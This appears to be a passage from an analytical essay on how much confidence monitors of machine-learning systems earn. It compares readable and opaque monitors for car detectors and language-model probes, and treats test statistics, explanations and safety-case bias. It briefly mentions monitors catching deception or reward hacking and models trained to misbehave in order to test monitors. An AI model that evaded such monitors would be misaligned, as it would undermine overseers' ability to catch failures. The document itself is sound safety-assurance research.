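A value of φ near 1 predicts that the detector will miss an object, and a value near 0 predicts that it won't. The first half of the rule is easy to understand, since any driver knows what "a dark city street on a clear night" means. The second half is a separate weighted sum for each group, with at least nine learned weights in each sum. An assessor could check the arithmetic but would struggle to explain why the weights have those values.

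The monitor learns from one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector erred, receives the correct answer, then adjusts. An image that resembles an existing group joins it and slightly shifts the group's prototype, while an unusual image starts a new group. The algorithm merges or deletes groups that contribute little to the predictions. Engineers can therefore continue training the existing monitor when they retrain the detector.

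Salvi and colleagues used images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector. After removing images with undefined labels, they had 6,127 for training and 2,626 for testing. The monitor formed ten groups and associated two of them with unreliable detection: clear nights on city streets with very low brightness, and overcast days on city streets.

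Salvi and colleagues used these groups to write a statement of operating conditions in the format of an international standard. It permits clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day. Two exceptions exclude the unreliable groups. A regulator or a driver could understand most of the statement. The exceptions are less clear, because each gives the prototype's exact scores (a brightness of 18.167, for example) but doesn't specify how close to them an image must be for the exclusion to apply. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its group poorly. Still, the statement lets a reader question why the detector should be reliable in snow but not on some overcast days, which a score alone would not allow.

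### What the rules caught

In the second half of the study, the monitor ran alongside the detector on test images that met the stated operating conditions. Salvi and colleagues trained other classifiers on the same data to do the same job, including a decision tree, which is also readable, and a neural network, which isn't. They gave each monitor three scores, all of them shares of the images tested:

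- Safety gain: the detector failed and the monitor raised an alarm.
- Residual hazard: the detector failed and the monitor stayed silent.
- Availability cost: the detector did not fail, but the monitor raised an alarm anyway.

None of these is a detection rate, but the first two together account for every failure, so

d = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

The table applies this to the failures that matter most, in which the detector missed a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The whole numbers in the last column are reconstructed to fit the published fractions. They suggest that the test contained only about 13 such failures.

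| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.50% | 3.2% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% | 23% | 3 of 13 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% | 38% | 5 of 13 |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% | 85% | 11 of 13 |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain and residual hazard without reducing availability. Yet Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor achieved "a better increase in safety" than other monitors while keeping the system available. The claim about availability is fair, since the fuzzy monitor seldom interrupted the car, but the table contradicts the claim about safety. They attribute the low safety gain to the operating conditions,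 which left the monitor little to improve. But dangerous failures remained within those conditions, and the other monitors caught some of them.

The table is weak evidence that readable monitors detect fewer failures. The two readable monitors caught the fewest and the neural network caught the most, but the network also raised a false alarm on 77 per cent of images. A monitor that raised alarms at random that often would catch at least 11 of 13 failures about 40 per cent of the time.

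The results for all missed objects, dangerous or not, are more informative because there were far more of them. The same formula gives detection rates of 4 per cent for the fuzzy rules, 7 per cent for the network, 39 per cent for naive Bayes and 47 per cent for the tree. A monitor that guessed at random, included for comparison, caught 51 per cent. Adding safety gain to availability cost gives the share of images on which each monitor raised an alarm, which was 3 per cent for the fuzzy rules, 8 per cent for the network, 39 per cent for naive Bayes, 40 per cent for the tree and 44 per cent for the random monitor. The monitors that caught more failures did so by raising more alarms. The tree's detection rate was somewhat higher than its alarm rate, but so was the random monitor's. Salvi and colleagues note that naive Bayes and the tree did no better than guessing.

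(The published fractions also seem to use two different totals, about 2,290 images for some monitors and 2,626 for others. This leaves the detection rates unchanged but makes small differences in availability cost unreliable.)

The most likely explanation is that the eight conditions contain very little information about when this detector fails. The detector may miss a car because a lorry hides half of it or because its colour matches the road, and the weather and average brightness don't capture either fact. An opaque monitor that uses the same eight conditions lacks the same information. The study therefore doesn't show that readable rules detect fewer failures than opaque monitors, because no monitor in it detected failures well enough for the difference to matter.

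### Eighteen crashes an hour

The rules were more useful in the safety case, where they served to choose and describe the operating conditions. The top claim is that the car will seldom hit a stopped car because its detector missed it. To support this, Salvi and colleagues worked out how often the detector missed something dangerous in each of the eight permitted groups, weighted each result by how common the group was, and added them up. The total was 0.232. They assumed that the car travels at 40 km/h, processes ten images a second and meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which works out at about one image in 450. They also assumed that every such miss causes a crash. The bound is then

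1.0 × 0.232 × 0.0022 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image

At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so the per-image bound allows about 18 crashes in each hour of driving. Salvi and colleagues leave the acceptable limit to a safety expert, but no expert would accept this rate.

The bound is also much too pessimistic because, as the paper explains, the car has a tracker that remembers an object through several missed detections, and a crash requires 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.232¹⁴, or roughly one in a billion. But successive images show the same object in the same light, so a detector that has missed it once will probably miss it again. The true figure lies between the bound and one in a billion, and the safety case needs evidence from video to estimate it.

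Salvi and colleagues expected the rate of dangerous failures in the test images to stay within the bound, but the observed rate, 13 in 2,626, is nearly ten times the bound. The test images may show a car ahead much more often than one image in 450, in which case the bound applies to a different kind of driving from the test.

The readable groups also let an assessor see how much each set of conditions contributes to the 0.232, and a developer can exclude the worst and recalculate. Engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues wanted this kind of help when they specified monitors. This analysis takes place before the car is on the road, and the developer could still install a different monitor to catch failures in use.

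### Pedestrian detectors with readable parts

The fuzzy monitor is readable because it uses only a small part of the image. A network can instead process the whole image but have final steps that are easier to follow. Patrick Feifel, working with the carmaker Opel, built pedestrian detectors this way. They are not monitors, but his work directly tests whether readability reduces the number of pedestrians a network finds.

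*Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) describes a network with four learned prototypes. The network converts each part of an image into a list of numbers and reports a pedestrian if the list is close enough to one of the prototypes. The steps that produce the list remain opaque. On a standard set of street scenes, the prototype network had an average miss rate of 13.78 per cent. An ordinary network without prototypes, which the researchers had simplified to make the comparison fair, had a miss rate of 14.90 per cent in their results table and 15.52 per cent in their text. The full version had a miss rate of 11.00 per cent. Someone could therefore cite the same paper to show that making a network understandable does not raise its miss rate, or that it raises it by nearly three percentage points. The comparison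 with the simplified network isolates the effect of the prototypes better, but a carmaker choosing a detector would also want to know how the best available one performs.

In his doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) argues that detectors should be judged on the pedestrians who matter most to a car, those who are clearly visible and reasonably close. He compares readable and ordinary networks on these pedestrians. One readable design uses prototypes. The other recognises named body parts (head, torso, arm and leg) and learns a reference point for each. The table gives miss rates for clearly visible pedestrians, averaged over several permitted numbers of ghost detections, where the network reports a pedestrian where there is none.

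| Readable design | Images | Pedestrians | Readable network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Real | Near | 0.16% | 1.16% |
| Prototypes | Real | Farther away | 3.66% | 3.07% |
| Body parts | Synthetic | Near | 2.44% | 2.71% |
| Body parts, larger network | Synthetic | Near | 3.38% | 3.24% |
| Body parts | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Near | 9.98% | 11.74% |

The readable networks did better in three rows and worse in two, and most of the differences are small. The real test images contain 416 clearly visible pedestrians at close range, so the difference of one percentage point in the first row amounts to about four people. The comparison also depends on the measure. When Feifel allowed one false detection of any kind per image, the body-part network missed slightly more near pedestrians than the ordinary one (1.92 against 1.73 per cent), but it missed fewer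 when he allowed one ghost detection in every ten images. These results show no sign that readable networks are consistently worse at detection, which supports Rudin's view in a field where she had been cautious.

It is less clear how much people's understanding improved. Feifel looked at the pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and found it hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another. An assessor would know that the network compares people with four reference points but not what those points represent. The body-part network is easier to understand because people chose and labelled the parts. It also allows a simple, readable check that every reported pedestrian contains at least one visible body part. This check could catch a ghost detection but not a pedestrian the network had missed, because there would be no report to check.

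The last row of the table is relevant to the argument that knowing a monitor's reasons gives evidence about cases outside the test set. The body-part network handled the change from synthetic to real images better, and its outlines of body parts were considerably more accurate. Feifel suggests that organising the network's internal representations around named parts helps it to generalise. But an ordinary network trained on real, labelled images missed only 0.24 per cent of near pedestrians, so a developer who could afford to label real images would gain far more from doing that than from making the network understandable.

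### Sparse features against plain probes

For language models, the closest comparison is between ordinary probes and monitors built on the labelled features that a sparse autoencoder produces, as in Anthropic's sketch of a safety case. The monitors built on these features should be easier to understand. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether they would also be as accurate. Its senior author, Neel Nanda, was sceptical that interpretability could reliably expose deception.

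The researchers collected 113 tasks in which a probe has to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions were simple, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. Others required a judgement about grammar or logic. The researchers did most of the work on Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on a similar Llama model.

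To build a readable probe, the researchers ran "yes" and "no" examples through the model and measured how strongly each feature was active. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a simple weighted sum of them. They compared these probes with opaque methods, including the ordinary linear probe and four other standard methods. They evaluated each probe by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. On this measure, a perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

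Researchers who try many versions of a method and report only the best one make the method look better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method that did best on one set of examples for each task, then testing it on another set. They did this with and without sparse-feature probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes made the average result slightly worse.

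The researchers expected readable sparse features to help more when data were poor, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn spurious patterns. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, with far more examples of one answer than the other, and with up to half of the labels wrong. Sparse features gave no average advantage in any of these conditions.

They also changed the test texts so that they no longer resembled the training texts, for example by translating some into other languages and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters in others. The ordinary probe usually did better on these texts, even though understanding is supposed to be most valuable in this situation. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated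 the texts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate but incomplete, and an assessor who relied on it would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the monitor would work in French.

Other labels were wrong. One feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. A reviewer can check a label against examples, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but then she is relying on measurement again.

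The readable features did help find faults in the data. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical in a well-known collection. The combined vote of three language models differed from the collection's labels on about a quarter of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, perhaps because a single feature cannot adapt to bad labels as easily as a probe with thousands of weights can. Another feature that seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's was mainly active on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones.

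Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text, read the passages it scored highest, and found that they could have discovered both faults this way. A probe's weights may be opaque, but people can still learn something about it from its behaviour. Sparse features still have an advantage here because they separate several influences that a probe mixes into a single score.

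Some earlier studies had favoured sparse features, and the results differ because of how much work went into the alternative. In the basic comparison, which used only the last token of each text, sparse-feature probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When the researchers let the sparse-feature probes use the whole text but kept the ordinary probes to the last token, the share rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a good way of using the whole text too. A later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that the researchers had wanted sparse features to win, but each promising result disappeared once they had worked as hard on the alternative.

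These results are limited evidence about safety because few of the tasks resemble deception or sabotage, both models are small by current standards, and the measure of success averages over all alarm thresholds. Anthropic's sketch requires an extremely low false alarm rate, and a probe with the better average could still perform worse at that rate. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention a study by Jack Gallifant and colleagues in which sparse features did better than ordinary probes on safety-related texts, although the ordinary probes used only a single token.

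Later work gives a possible reason for the poor results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real language models may be easier or harder to analyse. But if a sparse autoencoder misses most of what a model represents, a monitor built on it will miss information that an ordinary probe can use.

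### Monitors that read different material

The two kinds of probe read the same activations, so the difference in their scores comes from how they use those activations. Comparing a probe with a language model that reads the chain of thought is harder, because the two differ in what they read as well as in how they judge it. If the language model scored higher, the reason might be that the chain of thought contains more evidence than the activations do.

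Testing a monitor with and without the chain of thought also measures the effect of what the monitor reads, not of whether people can understand the monitor. OpenAI found that a monitor missed less when it saw both a model's actions and its reasoning, and METR succeeded in detecting when a model had used a clue. Both results show that text people can read may contain a great deal of evidence, but in both cases an opaque model read it. To find out how much more an understandable rule would miss, a researcher could search the same texts for a list of suspicious phrases such as "Let's hack". An assessor could understand the list in a minute, but it would presumably miss any model that expressed the same idea in other words.

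The comparison also depends on how much computing each monitor needs. As an invented example, suppose that a text reader detects 95 per cent of hazards in the sessions it reads, and a probe detects 60 per cent. If the developer has only enough computing power to run the text reader on one session in five, chosen at random, it detects 19 per cent of all hazards. The probe needs little enough computing to run on every session, so it detects 60 per cent. The text reader detects more hazards than the probe only if it reads more than about 63 per cent of sessions. A fair test would use the same sessions, false alarm rate and amount of computing for both monitors.

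### Where readability costs detections

Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear trade-off between performance and simplicity within the readable method. Probes with 128 features did better than probes with 16, and dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once gave better probes, but both changes make a monitor harder to understand. Rudin's CORELS algorithm explicitly penalizes every extra rule because longer rule lists are also harder to understand. A developer can measure this trade-off before choosing a monitor by testing monitors of several lengths and recording how many failures each one catches.

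Understandable monitors are also likely to perform worse when people have to describe in a few words something that the network represents in thousands of numbers. The label "mentions of living rooms" left out the language, which turned out to matter. Sparse features are especially prone to this problem because an algorithm finds them after training, and someone then has to guess what they mean. The body parts in Feifel's network were part of its training from the start. That may be why his readable network adapted better to new images while the sparse-feature probes adapted worse, but the tasks differ so much that this is only a guess.

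An understandable monitor should miss few failures that an opaque one would catch when the signs of failure can be described in terms people already use. If a detector fails mainly in fog, a rule about visibility can catch most of its failures, and a neural network adds little. If it fails because cars are half hidden, neither a rule about the weather nor a neural network given only weather data will help. Developers can tell which situation they are in by giving an opaque monitor the same readable inputs as the rules. If it does much better than the rules, the rules are too simple. If it does equally badly, as in the study by Salvi and colleagues, the inputs are inadequate.

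Comparisons between readable and opaque monitors depend on how much work went into each. Feifel's prototypes looked better against a simplified network than against the full one, and the sparse features looked better than ordinary probes until someone improved the probes. Comparisons can also be biased against readable monitors, because a developer who prefers an opaque monitor has little incentive to build a good readable one. Rudin proposes that anyone introducing a black box should report how well readable methods performed. The proposal would also need to require developers to report how hard they tried to make those methods work.

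## How much confidence each kind of evidence earns

An assessor who knows from a fair comparison which of two monitors caught more failures must still decide how strong a claim the result supports. A monitor that caught 13 failures out of 13 has the same measured detection rate as one that caught 3,000 out of 3,000, but only the larger test gives good grounds for claiming a detection rate of 99.9 per cent. If she has also read the monitor's rules, or its explanations of its alarms, she must decide how much confidence that adds. She can use statistics to work out fairly precisely how much confidence a test justifies. She can also put a figure on the confidence that understanding the monitor adds, provided someone has measured how well reviewers recognise a faulty monitor.

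### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a monitor misses a share q of hazards. The chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To claim a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, a developer has to show that q is at most one in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 hazardous cases if the monitor misses none of them, or about 4,700 if it misses one. In the hypothetical pedestrian example, the network fails to detect one pedestrian in 1,000, so engineers would have to record about three million encounters to collect 3,000 hazardous cases.

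Harmless cases are much easier to find. The limit worked out earlier for Anthropic's sketch was a false alarm rate of one in two million. To show that the rate is below this limit, a developer would need six million harmless sessions without an alarm, which a widely used chatbot can supply.

A small test can still rule out some claims. The fuzzy-rule monitor for cars caught none of about 13 dangerous failures. The same formula, applied to catches instead of misses, puts an upper bound of about 21 per cent on its true detection rate. An assessor can therefore reject any claim that the monitor catches most such failures, but can't rule out that it catches one in five. By the same calculation, a monitor that caught all 13 might still miss one in five.

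The n in the formula counts independent cases, and there can be far fewer of these than recordings. Three thousand images from ten foggy drives show only ten patches of fog. The developers in Anthropic's sketch test their monitor on three models trained to misbehave, and they could record thousands of transcripts from each. But if the question is whether the monitor would work on another misbehaving model, n is three, and success on all three is compatible with failure on up to 63 per cent of such models.

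### When the conditions or the model change

A test result holds when the hazards in use are like those in the test and occur in roughly the same proportions. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 hazardous cases occurred in fog and the monitor caught them all. For fog alone, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5 per cent. If the car moves to a city where half of all hazards occur in fog, the tests no longer rule out an overall miss rate of almost 5 per cent, nearly 50 times the rate the developer claimed.

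Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted the same problem in conventional software. Engineers could not use tests from one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another, because they had no measure of how demanding an environment was. Operating conditions can also change after release and produce situations that nobody considered during design, as Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI*.

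Retraining changes how a model fails. The closest equivalent in conventional software is a repair, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that most statistical models assumed repairs worked. A bad repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

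By that standard, a developer that retrains its network every month needs 3,000 new misses every month. Reusing the old images helps only partly, because the new network may get many of them right, and those images no longer test whether the monitor catches misses. Once engineers have adjusted a monitor several times to catch the misses in one test set, its success on that set is weak evidence that it will catch the misses in any other.

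### Failures too rare to test for

Testing can demonstrate a miss rate of one in 1,000, but the top-level claim in a safety case is often far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

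They calculated what failure-free operation can show. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is therefore one half. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have watched a billion, or about 114,000 years. Frontier AI developers would face the same difficulty. By the 3/n rule, a public chatbot would have to run for 30 million years without a catastrophe before testing alone could show that it met the early sketch's limit of one catastrophe in ten million years.

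Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

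An observer's prior belief can make up the difference. In the simplest version of the model, this belief works like b extra hours of failure-free operation. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after 1,000 hours of testing, b must be 999,000. Almost all the final confidence then comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs its own scientific basis.

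A good track record justifies only limited confidence in the next system. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successes in a row, that chance is about 86 per cent, and only if the next project resembles the earlier ones.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers had therefore become more important. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this program is hiding misses, no number of clean tests will raise confidence much above 95 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits on what testing can establish that other writers had attributed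 to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can afford.

### What an explanation is worth

An assessor can weigh any piece of evidence by asking how much more probable it would be if the monitor were sound than if it were not. This is the likelihood ratio:

L = P(evidence | sound) / P(evidence | unsound)

To update her confidence, she multiplies her starting odds by L. At 50 per cent, the odds are one to one, so the new odds are L to one. The table shows three invented cases in which she starts at 50 per cent and reads an explanation of how the monitor works.

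| Sound monitors whose explanation convinces | Unsound monitors whose explanation convinces | L | Confidence after a convincing explanation | Confidence after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |

Explanations of sound monitors convince the reader equally often in every row. The difference between 56 and 90 per cent comes entirely from how often explanations of unsound monitors convince her, which is why the experiments on human reviewers matter so much here. A reader who accepts nearly every explanation learns little from a convincing one. In the middle row, a convincing explanation raises her confidence by only six points, while an unconvincing one lowers it by 25.

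Reading more explanations helps only if her mistakes are independent. Ten convincing explanations, each with the middle row's ratio, would raise her confidence to about 92 per cent if each gave her a fresh chance to notice the flaw. But if the monitor's explanations all hide the flaw in the same way, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

Likelihood ratios also put explanations and tests on the same scale. Suppose a sound monitor catches 99.99 per cent of hazards. Each clean test is slightly more probable for a sound monitor than for a worse one, so a long enough series of clean tests provides as much evidence of soundness as an explanation.

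| Detection rate of the unsound monitor | Clean tests that match the 90/70 explanation | Clean tests that match the 90/10 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 21 |
| 99% | 25 | 221 |
| 99.9% | 279 | 2,440 |

Explanations could save the most testing where reviewers are probably worst at judging them. If the alternative to a sound monitor is a very bad one, even an excellent reviewer replaces only 21 tests, and engineers might as well run them. If the alternative is only slightly worse than sound, as in the bottom row, an excellent reviewer could save thousands of tests, but no reviewer is likely to be that good. She may notice that a contrast rule ignores mud on the lens, but she has little chance of telling from the rule alone whether the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

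Someone also has to measure L. A developer could show reviewers 20 sound monitors and 20 with planted flaws, and count how many of each they accept. If the reviewers accepted 18 sound monitors and two flawed ones, L would be about nine. But with so few cases, the true share of flawed monitors they accept could be as high as 32 per cent. L would then be under three, and a convincing explanation would raise confidence from 50 per cent to only 74 per cent.

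### Starting from partial knowledge

The starting figure of 50 per cent was arbitrary, and a full Bayesian analysis would require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible miss rate before the tests began. Zhao and colleagues warn that the usual ways of filling in what she doesn't know can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. For neural networks, they recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior knowledge she can justify and then calculates the worst result compatible with it.

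Her knowledge might be an upper limit on the average failure rate, a degree of confidence that the rate is below some value, or a probability that the system never fails at all. Suppose she has confidence θ that a monitor misses at most a share ε of hazards, and wants to establish the weaker claim that it misses at most p. The least favourable assumption puts the monitor exactly at ε if it is good and only just above p if it is bad, because a monitor that barely fails the requirement is the hardest to expose. After n clean tests, her confidence in the claim is then at least

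θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table works this out for an invented case in which ε is one in 10,000 and p is one in 1,000.

| Starting confidence θ | After 1,000 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 56% | 76% | 95% | 2,991 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 830 |

Evidence of understanding could be part of the case for θ. In the previous example, the better explanation gave 90 per cent and the weaker one 56 per cent. The better explanation reduces the necessary testing by about three quarters, and the weaker one by less than a tenth. To claim this reduction, a developer would have to show that its reviewers could tell sound monitors from unsound ones, with "sound" defined as a miss rate of one in 10,000.

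Zhao and colleagues do not use understanding this way themselves. In their example, θ comes from formal verification. Engineers prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout a small region around each of many known inputs, and ε is the share of all possible inputs outside those regions. θ is less than 100 per cent because the verification software may have bugs and two very similar inputs may have different correct answers. Zhao and colleagues treat interpretability as a separate property with its own score, the share of inputs for which the explanation agrees with a person's. Their method can include further prior knowledge if there is a sound argument for it, but they regard quantifying most development work as an open problem that will require expert judgement.

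Knowing that a system never fails would be especially valuable. A system with a 90 per cent probability of being perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, whereas a system with even a very low failure rate will eventually fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that good development practice is evidence of perfection and does not by itself support any particular failure rate. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test a theory of certification that derives a cautious prediction of failure-free operation from confidence that the software has no faults.

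This route looks much less promising for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2020 that developers should aim for a "possible perfect" network, apart from errors that no classifier could avoid. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), written partly by two of the same researchers, describes such a network as unlikely to exist for any real application because failures are too easy to find. A short readable rule can be free of programming faults without covering every hazard. For example, an assessor could be certain that a contrast alarm works exactly as its designers intended and still expect it to miss a pedestrian behind a lorry.

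Conservative inference uses cautious assumptions about prior knowledge, but the published results also depend on the tests being independent and on the system and its environment staying the same. Zhao and colleagues point to research that relaxes each assumption, including a version of the method for systems that change. In the meantime, they write, developers with too little evidence can restrict how people use the system and relax the restrictions as confidence grows.

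### Which claims understanding can support

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the evidence in a safety case into four categories. The table applies them to the pedestrian case, and its last two columns extend Burton's scheme to the dispute about monitors.

| Category of evidence | Example | What understanding can support | What requires tests |
|---|---|---|---|
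| 1. Measured failure rate of the whole system | How often the car fails to respond to a pedestrian | The choice of conditions to test | The rate itself |
| 2. Weaknesses of the model | The network often misses people in fog | An account of why it misses them | How many of its misses that account explains |
| 3. Measures during operation | A monitor, or a lower speed in fog | Which errors the measure could respond to | The share of those errors it catches |
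| 4. Measures during design | More foggy images in training | The choice of what to change | Whether the change reduced failures |

Burton places explainability methods in category 2. He writes that they may not "directly measure properties that could lead to errors", though they can increase confidence in other analyses. For example, an engineer might use a heat map to investigate why the network got an image wrong. Burton places monitors in category 3 and judges them by the proportion of dangerous errors they deal with, measured separately for each class of error. Nobody can determine that proportion by reading a monitor's rules, so Burton's scheme favours the second position on the central claim about any monitor.

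He gives understanding a larger role in making the test results credible. Failures are more likely on some inputs than on others, so a large random sample is not enough. The lower the failure rate a developer wants to claim, the more it has to know about what causes errors and where they occur. In the fog example, engineers who suspected that fog was the main danger could test 300 foggy cases instead of 30. If the system passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in fog would fall from 9.5 to 1 per cent.

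Understanding a monitor can also establish that it will not catch something, sometimes without any tests. Anyone who knows the design of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, can see that its autoencoder cannot detect a pedestrian the network has overlooked. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector pairs types of error with possible safeguards, such as plausibility checks for some false detections and comparison with other sensors for some misses. For some misclassifications, it lists no safeguard during operation. An assessor who finds this gap knows that the other categories have to cover it.

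Burton thinks no category of evidence is normally enough by itself. Even a good combination leaves what he calls a "leap of faith" from the evidence to the system's real performance, and the assessor's task is to keep that leap as small as possible.

### Updating the estimate in use

Data from use can shorten the leap, because they come from the conditions that matter. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to collect them without averaging away the dangerous conditions. A component can first run in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but has no control over the vehicle. Engineers divide its operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dusk, and count successes r and failures s in each. The estimated success rate E and the remaining uncertainty u are

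E = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here a is a prior guess at the success rate, weighted as two observations. If the system assigns rain a probability of 80 per cent, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector and a labelled set of driving images. Their results for detecting people show how an average can be misleading.

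| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure is precise and almost identical to the one for clear days, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only five of 22 people. Herd and colleagues discuss this as a case of too little data, in which engineers should test more or restrict use. Saying there is too little data is probably too cautious. If the 22 people are independent cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, so the detector is clearly worse there than on a clear day. The evidence is weaker if many of the 22 appear in the same few photographs.

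Changing the prior guess from 10 to 90 per cent raised the fog estimate only from 22 to 28 per cent and made almost no difference for clear days. An engineer's understanding of the detector could inform this guess, but the guess has the weight of only two observations, so its effect soon fades as observations accumulate. It still matters a great deal when there is only one observation. For example, the collection contained a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. With a neutral guess, the estimated success rate was 33 per cent instead of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

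The method has a serious weakness after retraining or any other change in performance, because old observations count as much as new ones. If a monitor caught 10,000 hazards in a row before an update and only 50 of the next 100 after it, the estimate would still be about 99.5 per cent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the overall figure leaves out situations nobody has defined or encountered. Dividing the conditions more finely would help, but a realistic list of conditions produces so many combinations that most would have little or no data.

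Another difficulty in applying the method to a monitor is that a hazard it misses in ordinary use may leave no record, whereas the images in the study came with correct answers. Someone would have to look for misses in a random sample of the cases the monitor passed, or find them with a different sensor. Otherwise the failure count would stay low because nobody had noticed the misses.

### Assessors who want to say yes

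These calculations depend on an assessor who weighs the evidence fairly. Nancy Leveson of MIT, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, doubts that people will. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen. A safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe, so the format may encourage this bias. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

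A biased assessor considers only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, L. She correctly expects a sound monitor to produce such a clear explanation, but doesn't ask how often an unsound one would do the same. If she accepts unsound monitors as readily as sound ones, L is one, and her confidence should not have changed.

Selective reporting can also inflate the measured performance of opaque monitors. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of hazards has a 37 per cent chance of catching all the hazards in a test of 100. If a developer tests three such monitors on separate sets of 100 hazards and reports only the best result, the chance that the reported result is perfect rises to about 75 per cent. An assessor who sees only that result will overestimate the monitor, so she should ask how many tests the developer ran and what the other results were.

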